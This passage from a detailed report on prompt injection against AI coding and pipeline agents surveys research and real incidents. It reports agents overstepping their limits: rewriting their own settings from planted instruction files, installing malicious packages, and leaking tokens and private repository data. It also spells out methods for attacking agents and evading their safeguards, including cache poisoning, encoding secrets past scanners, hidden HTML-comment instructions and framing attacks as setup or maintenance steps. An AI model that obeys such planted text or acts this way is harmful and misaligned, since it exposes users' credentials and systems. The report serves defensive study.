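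*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) suggests that the error message alone might not have been enough. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of harness and model on projects with attacks in their setup materials. In one project, an error message told the user to install a package that the project's documentation never mentioned. With every combination, the agent refused to install it in all ten runs. The agents noticed that the package wasn't in the README or the list of dependencies, and that the project already contained a module that did the job.

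In the 0DIN project, the message and the notes agreed, which looks like confirmation to an agent even though the same attacker wrote both. The tests also differed in what the agent had to do, since 0DIN's command ran part of the project itself and Bagmar and Saraf's fetched an outside package. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, but it fits with Ghostcommit, where supporting files made a strange rule look established.

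### An agent that changes its own settings

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an attack whose effects outlast the session. The report followed a real incident in which Forever's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it had come from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the company's report to 22 October.

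A web page can often save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, depending on the browser and its settings. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that the attack also requires someone to start an agent in that folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. About half of Forever's customers had run an agent in Downloads, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. The agent can also download the file itself, since about a quarter of the sessions Forever recorded opened a browser.

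When the researchers opened Codex in a folder with the planted file and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings to add an entry for a server called "project tools" and then installed the package. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those attempts used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, inside an isolated virtual machine.

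The settings file that Codex changed applies to the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. The harness loaded the entry as part of its normal configuration, so the attack no longer depended on the model's judgment. Chang and colleagues classify such injections as agent-modifying and warn that removing the original text may not end the attack. Here, even if the user deleted the AGENTS.md file and stayed out of the Downloads folder, the attacker's program would still run in each new session.

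Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different CLAUDE.md file for it. In it, they told the agent to save a small settings change, which they described as the company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's traffic to a server the researchers controlled instead of directly to Anthropic. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses ones that look wrong, but it made this one in about 50% of tests. Each diverted request carried the user's login token, which the researchers replayed to take over the account.

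The researchers could also run code on the machine. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could pose as the model and send back commands to run with the sandbox off. In about a fifth of tests, this worked without a restart because the planted file got Claude Code to launch a helper agent that connected through their server immediately. Mynavi News and Clubic both apply the 50% figure to running code or completing the whole attack. Help Net Security's more detailed account gives 50% for the settings change and about a fifth for running code in the same session.

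These rates come from a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, and the 90% and the 50% measure different attacks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two products. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* also cautions that an attack's success depends on how the user has configured the agent and what it is allowed to do. The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. That is true of reading the file, but it is a less convincing defense of letting an agent rewrite the settings that govern its later sessions.

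### Why setup, repair and maintenance are good cover

The file that fooled Codex was 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidance, but Codex refused a short request to install the same package. Bagmar and Saraf cite a similar finding by Qu and colleagues, in which explicit malicious instructions to coding agents succeeded 0% of the time under strong defenses, while the same payload in documentation that the agents reused succeeded in 11.6–33.5% of cases.

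*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes two styles of injection. Coercive text is meant to override the task, for instance by imitating a system alert. The other style presents the harmful action as a step the agent must complete before it can carry out the user's request. *MetaPI* (2026) found successful injections presented as corrections to outdated records, platform requirements, or safety and cleanup steps. These framings give the agent a reason to comply and make refusing look like leaving the job unfinished.

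The harmful step also resembles the legitimate steps around it. Setting up a project involves downloading and running strangers' code, often from unfamiliar addresses. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the README required users to install everything through the project's own setup command, which silently pointed the installer at an attacker's package server. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, went ahead with the installation in all ten runs. Its reasoning routinely quoted the server's address and took it for internal company infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness traced what the command did, unpacked the suspicious package without installing it, and refused every time.

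An agent can fail to use what it knows when it is carrying out a setup task. Bagmar and Saraf tested all nine combinations on projects that required versions of popular packages with published security flaws. In 270 runs no agent declined to install one, although the models could recite the flaws when asked directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused one such package in two of ten runs, and in all ten when the researchers added an instruction to check versions against known flaws. In another case an agent installed a package with a misspelled name. When the researchers later asked whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped.

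Asking for a security review is not a reliable defense, because an attacker can disguise the harmful step as part of the review. The AI Now Institute added a short section to a library's README recommending a script that "usually highlights important security issues". The script mentioned several well-known checking tools and also launched a malicious program. The researchers expected Claude Code to inspect that program, so they supplied harmless source code under a matching name and copied fragments of it into the program. Claude Code and Codex concluded that the script was safe and useful for the review and ran it without asking the user. Claude Code had caught jqwik's blunt order to delete tests and code, though the institute says other agents did not.

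The right framing can get an AI assistant to run even a plainly destructive command. Chang and colleagues describe a PDF of setup instructions that a user asked Claude to follow. Claude rejected a destructive command written directly in the PDF, but ran one when the instructions told it to decode some text and execute the result.

Agents sometimes stop without having spotted an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, even when the injected text told it not to ask questions. This defeated attacks that relied on the agent finishing the job alone. But a developer who wants to leave an agent working overnight will find those questions a nuisance, and products increasingly offer modes that reduce them.

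Maintenance is the most dangerous of these covers because deletion is a normal part of it. Developers routinely clear build folders, reset test databases and shut down unused servers, and they ask agents to do it for them. According to CyberInsider, the Amazon Q order was framed as system maintenance. A command that resets a test database can differ from one that destroys the live database only in the address and password.

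## Attacks on agents that sort issues and review code automatically

A developer who tells an agent to set up a project has at least chosen the project, and may glance at the screen while it works. Many agents in build pipelines have no such user, because a stranger can start them by filing a bug report.

Many of these agents run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. Developers define each automated job in a file called a workflow, which specifies the event that starts it, such as a new issue, a new pull request or a scheduled time. GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine, called a runner, and discards the machine when the job ends. Steps that need credentials usually receive them as environment variables, and GitHub also issues each run a token for the project's repository. The workflow's settings determine whether that token grants permission only to read code or also to change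 it and publish releases.

An attacker gains little by deleting files on a runner, because GitHub is about to discard it. Stealing the runner's credentials is much more useful, because they keep working after the runner is gone. An approval prompt would not help, because nobody is there to answer it.

### Aikido's study of GitHub workflows

Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, describes workflows with this weakness. They put the text of an issue, pull request or commit message into the model's prompt, and they give the agent a privileged token and tools that can use it. Aikido found this pattern in workflows built on Google's Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. At least five Fortune 500 companies had affected workflows, but this count does not show that any of them were broken into. Aikido had confirmed a way to exploit only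 some of the workflows, and exploiting some would have required the attacker to already be a collaborator on the project.

The most detailed example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, an open-source coding agent, where a Gemini model sorted incoming issues. The model could only print text and view, edit or comment on issues, and had no general shell. Aikido made a private copy of the project and filed an issue about a broken login button, with instructions to the model below the complaint. The model followed them and wrote its API key and GitHub token into the body of the issue, where anyone could have read them on the public project.

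Google's workflow passed the issue's text through environment variables, which prevents an older attack where an outsider's text runs as part of a shell command, but the model still read the text. Aikido demonstrated the attack using only test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. According to CyberScoop, Daelman thinks the underlying problem lies in how most AI models work and that Gemini was not an isolated case.

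By default, the Claude Code and Codex integrations run only when the person who triggered the workflow can write to the repository. A project can turn this check off so that the agent also responds to people without write access. Daelman called that setting extremely dangerous for Claude Code and found that it almost always allowed an attacker to leak a privileged token. Keeping the issue's text out of the prompt didn't help, since Claude could fetch the issue with its own tools. Codex was vulnerable only if the project had also weakened a second setting.

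Somebody later tried a real attack on the Gemini CLI repository in an issue from July 2026. It was one of 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests. The visible text reported a crash caused by special characters in an API key. A hidden comment addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name, invented a "maintenance verification mode" for it and told it to store an encoded copy of the GitHub token in a variable named like its normal output. Any later step that printed the variable would have leaked the token, and the encoding would have bypassed GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs. The attacker had evidently first read the project's workflow files, which are public.

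### Cline, from an issue title to a published release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant available as an editor extension or a command-line tool. On 21 December 2025 its team added a workflow in which Claude examined every new issue. The team gave Claude shell access and turned on the setting that lets strangers trigger the workflow. Later that month the security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how one issue could lead to a malicious release of Cline, and he described the method in *Clinejection* (2026).

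The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like a tool error, with an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address began with Cline's own name but could lead to code in an attacker's copy of the repository. Installing the package ran a script inside it that Claude had no chance to inspect first. Claude installed the package in every test Khan ran on a copy of the project.

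An attacker who got this far would have had code running on the runner but little to steal. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the job's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not push code. The job held no publishing tokens. A reviewer who looked only at its permissions might have considered it fairly safe.

The attacker could reach other workflows through the cache, where GitHub Actions stores downloaded libraries so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. Workflows on a project's main branch share this cache. The attacker could not overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub removes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. The attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until the genuine libraries were removed, then save altered ones under the same names. At about 2 a.m. UTC, another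 workflow built and published Cline's nightly preview. It would load the altered libraries and run the attacker's code in a job that held the tokens for publishing to npm and two editor extension marketplaces.

Development was connected to production in two places here. First, the cache connected a job that any stranger could start to a job that could publish software. Second, a token taken from the nightly job could publish a regular release to every user, even though the nightly build looked like a development product. The extension marketplaces issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and regular extensions. On npm, both kinds of release used the same package.

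Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The page the team checked showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

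On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only addition was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline had told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token could upload straight to npm without that approval. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

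The unauthorized release was a real attack, but how the attacker got the token is less certain. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly workflow failed in a way that matched traces of Khan's publicly available cache-poisoning tool. Khan considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also says that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* argues that the attacker found Khan's test project before Khan announced anything. The workflow failures fit that account, since they came about a week before the announcement.

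The attack affected far fewer installations than some of the coverage might suggest. Khan's warning mentioned Cline's 5 million installs, but that figure measured how many people a malicious update might reach, and Rizwan reports that the attacker never altered the editor extensions. The security company StepSecurity put downloads of version 2.3.0 at roughly 4,000, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* repeats that figure. The number of people affected may be lower still, because automated systems also download packages. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who rated the overall impact as low, partly because the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. However, the attacker could have put anything in that script, including a program to steal users' passwords.

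Cline removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also gave up long-lived npm tokens and now publishes to npm only through GitHub Actions, with a signed record that ties each version to a particular workflow run. An attacker therefore has no permanent npm token to steal and use later. Code that gets into the publishing job could still misuse it while it runs, so the change to the cache matters just as much.

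### Comment and Control

Khan's attack needed the cache because the issue-sorting job had few valuable credentials, but other agents ran on machines that held them. In April 2026 Aonan Guan published the hidden HTML comment attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, along with attacks on an agent from Anthropic and one from Google. Guan called the method Comment and Control because the attacker sends instructions and receives stolen credentials through GitHub, without needing a server. All three attacks were demonstrations, and Guan carried out two of them with researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

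Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's write-up, explains that the tool put a pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt. Guan wrote a title that made Claude list the machine's running processes and their environment variables, and Claude posted the credentials it found as a "security finding". The researchers attacked Google's Gemini CLI Action with an issue title and increasingly insistent comments, and the agent then published its own API key.

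GitHub had given Copilot three additional protections, and Guan got past all three. The first removed sensitive variables from the shell that Copilot used, but a command in the shell could still read them from the program that had started the shell. The second scanned Copilot's changes for text that looked like a token, and Guan evaded the scan by encoding the output. The third was a firewall that blocked unapproved addresses. It had to allow GitHub because Copilot delivers its work there, so Guan was able to recover four encoded credentials from an ordinary pull request.

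The three companies confirmed the findings but changed fairly little. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, updated its documentation and blocked the one command Guan had used to list processes. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan thought Anthropic should have given the agent only the tools a review requires. Guan says another command can read the same information, but did not test a complete attack after the change. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions but did not change the agent's tools.

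GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue without significant risk. It reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's own code to show that the filter was supposed to prevent this. GitHub then called the problem an architectural limitation that it was working to reduce. Techzine notes that GitHub's plans for Actions, published the month before, included more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

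How exposed a project is depends on what starts its agent. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on a pull request from somebody else's copy of the repository, so the attack on Claude's reviewer works only if the project has made an exception. The Gemini and Cline attacks started with issues, so they needed no exception. Copilot had the most protections of the three, and the attack on it was the only one that needed a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent.

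### GitLost

An attacker does not need to steal a credential if the agent will use its access for the attacker and post the result in public. The security company Noma demonstrated this on 7 July 2026 with an attack called GitLost. The attack targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets developers describe a job in ordinary language and have Claude or Copilot carry it out inside GitHub Actions.

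Noma wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow started when GitHub's automation assigned the issue. The agent then fetched the README of a private repository in the same organization and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but they failed once Noma added the word "additionally" to its instructions. A plausible guess, from a reader quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), is that the word made the instruction look like a continuation of the current task instead of a new one.

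The attack worked only because the organization in Noma's test had given the agent read access to its other repositories. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that agentic workflows can't read other repositories without an additional access token. An organization that never added one was not exposed to this version of the attack. There may be a good reason to add the token, though, since an agent that answers questions about a product often needs to read more than one repository.

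The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that GitHub had neither fixed the flaw in code nor documented it. A month earlier, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) had announced that these workflows could run on the temporary token that Actions supplies, so projects no longer had to store a long-lived personal one. The change leaves fewer powerful tokens for an attacker to find, but it doesn't protect an organization that deliberately gives its agent access to private repositories and lets it reply to strangers.

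### The Azure DevOps finding

Later in July, the security company Manifold demonstrated a similar leak through Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and running build pipelines. In this case, a person started the agent by asking it to review a pull request. The agent connected to Azure DevOps through Microsoft's official Model Context Protocol server and had all of the reviewer's permissions.

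*Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker who could contribute to one project but had no access to another. The attacker opened an ordinary-looking pull request with instructions in an HTML comment. During the review, the agent started a pipeline in the second project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted its contents on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. The reviewer was allowed to do each of these things, so the agent was a confused deputy, meaning that it used the reviewer's permissions on the attacker's behalf. Manifold got the same result with Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool.

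Microsoft already had a partial defense in the same server. When the agent fetched a wiki page or a build log, the server put markers around the text to identify it as outside content. The tool that fetched pull requests didn't do this, although a pull request's description is the obvious place for an outsider to write. The source code still had this gap on 21 July.

Manifold ran the test with approval prompts switched off. With them on, a human reviewer might have questioned why a code review needed to start a pipeline in a different project. The finding is therefore less serious for developers who read each request, but Manifold notes that teams are moving toward reviews that start automatically, with no human reviewer to approve requests.

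### Separating the job that reads from the job that acts

After a command is blocked or a warning is added, the agent still reads strangers' text while holding secrets. A better fix for a pipeline is to split the work between two jobs. The first reads the issue or pull request, but has no secrets and can only propose actions. The second has permission to act, so it checks the proposals and carries out only those that pass.

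GitHub built Agentic Workflows around this idea before Noma's attack. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in a container, an isolated part of the runner, and that other containers hold its credentials. The agent sends requests to its language model through a proxy that adds the key. A separate gateway holds the GitHub token and lets the agent read from the repository. If somebody tricks the agent into listing its environment variables, as Guan did, those two credentials should not be among them. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can contact.

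The agent can't post a comment or open a pull request itself. It lists the actions it proposes, and none of them are carried out until it has finished. Ordinary programs then check the list against rules that the project set in advance. A project might allow comments but not pull requests, or no more than three pull requests in a run. The programs can also remove web addresses and anything that looks like a secret. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a second AI agent also looks for leaked secrets and malicious code before separate jobs make the changes, each with permission only for its own kind of action.

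This would have stopped the attack on Google's issue sorter at two points, because the agent would have had no tokens to copy into the issue and could not have edited the issue directly. The second AI agent is a weaker check than the fixed rules because it has to read text that an attacker may have influenced, so an injection could hijack it too. But it has no write permission, so the worst it can do is approve a bad proposal, and that proposal still has to be of a kind the project allows.

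Separate jobs are still vulnerable if they share something an attacker can alter. Cline had put its issue-sorting agent and its publishing tokens in separate jobs, but the jobs shared a cache. A privileged job therefore has to treat everything from the reading job as untrusted, including stored libraries and generated files. Khan also recommended publishing nightly builds under a different name, with credentials that work only for that name, so that a token stolen from the nightly job could not be used to publish a regular release.

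The split also did not prevent GitLost. GitHub's design permits the agent to post comments, and a private README may contain nothing that a filter for passwords and tokens would detect. GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that staging an agent's actions does not protect against overly broad permissions. An agent that answers strangers in public should therefore be able to read only what those strangers can read. GitHub said in March that it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on who wrote the text, but in Noma's test four months later the agent could still read a private repository and reply in a public one.

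## How often attacks succeed, and how often they occur

The demonstrations so far prove that particular attacks can work, usually on a target the researchers set up themselves. A team deciding how tightly to restrict its agents also needs to know how often attempted attacks succeed and how often people attempt them. Researchers measure success with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Published rates range from 0.5% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in test methods. There is far less evidence on how often attacks occur, and the best is a search for hidden text on GitHub that found 47 attacks.

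### The same poisoned projects, different requests

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, kept the attack constant and varied what the user asked for. They took 20 popular open-source projects and planted in each a command that sent a system file to a server standing in for the attacker's. The command was ordinary program code in a build file or a test file, with no text addressed to an AI. Their benchmark, CIPR, therefore measures whether an agent notices malicious code before running it. This is closely related to prompt injection but not quite the same, since a developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have sent the file.

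They ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 on four tasks, varying the phrasing and the amount of extra guidance. This came to 1,920 runs, all without approval prompts.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

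The attack was about 5.3 times as likely to succeed when Codex ran tests as when it fixed a bug. The paper calls this a 4.5-fold difference, which does not match its own rates. Fixing a bug involves reading and editing selected files, so Codex often had no reason to run the poisoned one. The low success rate during bug fixing does not indicate caution, because Codex hardly ever warned anyone during those runs.

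Running tests and installing a project both tend to execute the planted code, but the attack's success rate differed between the two tasks. Without extra guidance, Codex opened the poisoned file in 72% of test runs and 86% of installations. When it opened the file, the attack succeeded in 51% of test runs but only 26% of installations. A matched pair from the JavaScript library axios suggests why. When asked to install the project, Codex read the build settings, noticed a suspicious install step and flagged it before anything ran. When asked to run the tests, it read a poisoned file of test helpers, executed it and kept fixing and rerunning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent treats build settings as something to check and test files as something to run.

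The phrasing of the request mattered less. Very short, vague requests lowered the success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, and requests full of typing errors barely changed it. The paper explains the effect of short requests in two contradictory ways. It says in one place that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and so finds the poisoned file, and in another that the agent does less work and never reaches it. Logs from one project support the second explanation, since the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six when the request was short. If that holds generally, short requests offer some protection only because the agent does less of the job.

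Some runs included written security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. Compared with no guidance, the rules raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%. The warning often came after the command had run. With the rules, attack success fell from about 30% to 19% for installation tasks and rose from about 4% to 12% for bug fixing. Neither change is strong evidence about the rules' effect, because each figure is based on roughly 160 runs and most of the rise in bug fixing also appeared with ordinary guidance that contained no security rules.

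The team also tested other combinations of agent and model without extra guidance. The attack success rate for Codex was 23.0% with GPT-5.5, close to the 22.6% with the older GPT-5.4. It was only 7.7% for OpenCode, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.4, and 6.6% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between Codex and OpenCode on the same model may mean that the harness matters more than the model, as with Ghostcommit, but OpenCode also completed fewer of its tasks. The published results credit Claude Code with completing none in 610 runs, which suggests a fault in the setup or the scoring. An agent that gives up early may never reach the poisoned file, so the comparison between products is much weaker than the comparison between tasks.

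### People who keep trying

CIPR's attackers never changed their approach after a failure, but real attackers can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In 15 of the 41 scenarios, the target was a coding agent, and the attacker could plant text in places such as comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions.

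Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, it was 2.51% in the coding scenarios and 4.82% in those where an agent used other tools, such as email. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

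Contestants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger filing a bug report usually has to guess. Because of this advantage, Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker sends one message and the agent takes one turn.

Other parts of the scoring lowered the rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but passed the check on the reply in only about half of those, so its rate would have been nearly twice as high if the action alone had counted. A deleted database is still deleted even if the agent tells the user. The total also includes attempts that contestants never submitted for judging. They could see a model's response before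 deciding whether to submit an attack, and nearly 13% of the roughly 68,000 attacks they submitted succeeded.

Even when each attempt is unlikely to work, an attacker who makes many attempts can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^n$. At 0.5% per attempt, that gives 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, though. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios, so the 0.5% average combines scenarios where somebody found a working method with 24 where every attempt failed. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace during the contest, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

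The researchers reran 44 texts that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, and the texts worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. They also reran texts that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and none worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a project uses would therefore do best to practice on one that is hard to attack.

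Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated the retrying in *IterInject*. Their program plants a text, checks whether the agent obeyed, partly obeyed, spotted the attack or ignored it, and has a second model rewrite the text based on the result. The first disguises came from strategies used in the Gray Swan competition. On one benchmark of 248 cases, fixed texts succeeded less than 4% of the time against each of four models, compared with 33–90% for revised texts. On another benchmark the gain was smaller, from 32.9% to 47.8% for the most vulnerable model.

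Neither benchmark consists of coding work. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Code and fully reached five of nine goals, but they ran it with MiniMax-M2.1, another company's model, so the result applies to the harness and not to Claude. An attacker also needs to see what the agent did. Someone who plants a README and waits for strangers to download it may learn nothing from a failure, but a pipeline agent that answers issues in public gives the attacker that feedback each time it replies.

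### Text that the agent treats as its own instructions

Some of the highest success rates come from tests on instruction files. In 2025, a group led from Singapore Management University tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with a framework called AIShellJack. The group put 314 different malicious instructions into rule files, gave the assistant a normal coding task and logged the commands it ran. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the tests, in which success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so the range describes the tools of mid-2025.

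The logs are still useful for showing how much detail an agent fills in when an order is vague. In one case, the attacker did not need to know where cloud credentials were saved. Told to find them, the assistant began searching the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home directory because a full search was inefficient.

Newer agents can still be vulnerable. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a program that invents attacks and creates the files and web pages needed to carry them out. They mainly tested personal assistants that keep notes between sessions, such as OpenClaw, but also tested Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They split a lasting attack into two stages. In the first, outside text has to get the agent to write the attacker's instruction into its instruction file or install a malicious skill (a reusable package of instructions).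 In the second, the instruction is already in place and has to cause harm during a later task.

The attacks succeeded against Codex in 65% of cases at each stage, and against Claude Code in 26.7% at the first stage and 21.7% at the second. For both agents, attacks succeeded more often at getting them to edit their instruction files than to install a skill, and the rate for Codex on AGENTS.md was 76.7%. These results make the Downloads-folder attack, which also got agents to change their own settings, look less like an isolated case. In a smaller set of 30 ordinary injections, which didn't need to persist beyond the session, Codex followed seven and Claude Code five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

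The selection of cases inflates these figures. Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already worked in a trial on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After they had generated 1,500 cases, about 20% of the first-stage cases and 46% of the second-stage cases had passed. The 65% success rate against Codex is therefore for attacks already known to work on another agent, and Codex would presumably have resisted a larger share of the discarded ones. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Code, but it also completed fewer of the legitimate tasks (50% at the second stage, against 81.7% for Codex).

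On two older benchmarks, at most 1% of attacks succeeded against the same two models. On the new one, inside OpenClaw, outside text caused each model to save an attacker's instruction in more than 60% of cases. Li and colleagues take this as proof that the older tests are out of date. They are probably right, but the new test also starts from a set of attacks already shown to work, which would raise the rate even if the agents were no more vulnerable.

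### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The tests that produced rates of 2.51% and 65% differ in almost everything that affects the result, so the second group of agents is not necessarily 26 times as easy to hijack.

| Test | What the attacker plants | Second chances | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Program code in build or test files | None | The stolen file reaches a server | 8.6–45.5% for Codex, by task |
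| Dziemian and colleagues | Text in material the agent reads | Unlimited, and each failure counts | The harmful action, usually with a reply that hides it | 2.51% in coding scenarios |
| Chen and colleagues | Text in the results of tool calls | Repeated rewriting, and only the final outcome counts | The harmful action | 33–90% on one benchmark, not for coding |
| Liu and colleagues | Instructions in a rule file | A fixed list of 314 | The agent runs the attacker's commands | 41–84% in 2025 |
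| Li and colleagues | Text in files and web pages, or in saved instructions | Only attacks that had beaten another agent | A poisoned file, a malicious skill or a harmful action | 65% for Codex, 22–27% for Claude Code |

Retries alone can account for a large gap between reported success rates. Suppose an attacker fails four times, rewrites the text after each failure and succeeds on the fifth try. For the same agent behavior, the Gray Swan competition would record one success in five attempts, or 20%, while *IterInject* would record one success on one target, or 100%.

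Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, because the attackers and the scoring stay the same. The effect of the task in CIPR and the ranking of the models in the competition are therefore more informative than any of the absolute rates.

The rates also go out of date quickly. None of the five tests includes Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in September as an advance in coding. A newer model's general ability is not a safe guide to its resistance either. In the Gray Swan competition, the link between a model's score on a difficult science exam and its resistance to injection was weak and could have been due to chance, although Anthropic's larger models resisted better than its smaller ones.

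### Hidden text on GitHub

All of these attacks came from researchers or contestants. To find out what hidden commands other people plant, Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. About 95 million of these were the complete set of public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. The other 48 million or so came from a partial public archive reaching back to August 2025. They also checked the READMEs of the two million projects with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

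Searching for suspicious phrases was nearly useless because 116 of 123 matches in a trial on one month of text were false alarms, including ordinary English and security reports that quoted attacks. Nakibly and Babo instead looked for text that an agent receives but GitHub does not display. Outside READMEs, they looked for HTML comments.

After a filter had removed routine markers left by software, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. Two language models in turn reduced these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI. Of those, 7,890 contained only text from a project's own form for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies in automatically. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281. The human check was essential, since only 32 of the 1,019 items that the models had labeled as attacks really were attacks. (The reviewers found another 11 under a different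 label.)

Most of the 2,281 were harmless. In 1,519, projects were coordinating their own agents, for example with a note marking a task as taken so that other agents leave it alone. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, including dozens that asked Copilot to review in Japanese, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. The remaining 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

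Hidden text aimed at AI also appeared in the READMEs of 107 projects. Four of these READMEs contained attacks, but only two of the attack texts were distinct, because each appeared in a project and in a renamed copy of it. One text contained an encoded order to buy a digital token, and the other contained instructions for coding agents to download, launch and train a model without asking the user for confirmation.

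The average of one in 3.3 million is a poor guide for any particular project. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four between March and August 2026. A well-known project that lets an agent read every new issue should expect attempts, while attackers have little reason to target an obscure project with no such agent.

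### What the attackers wanted

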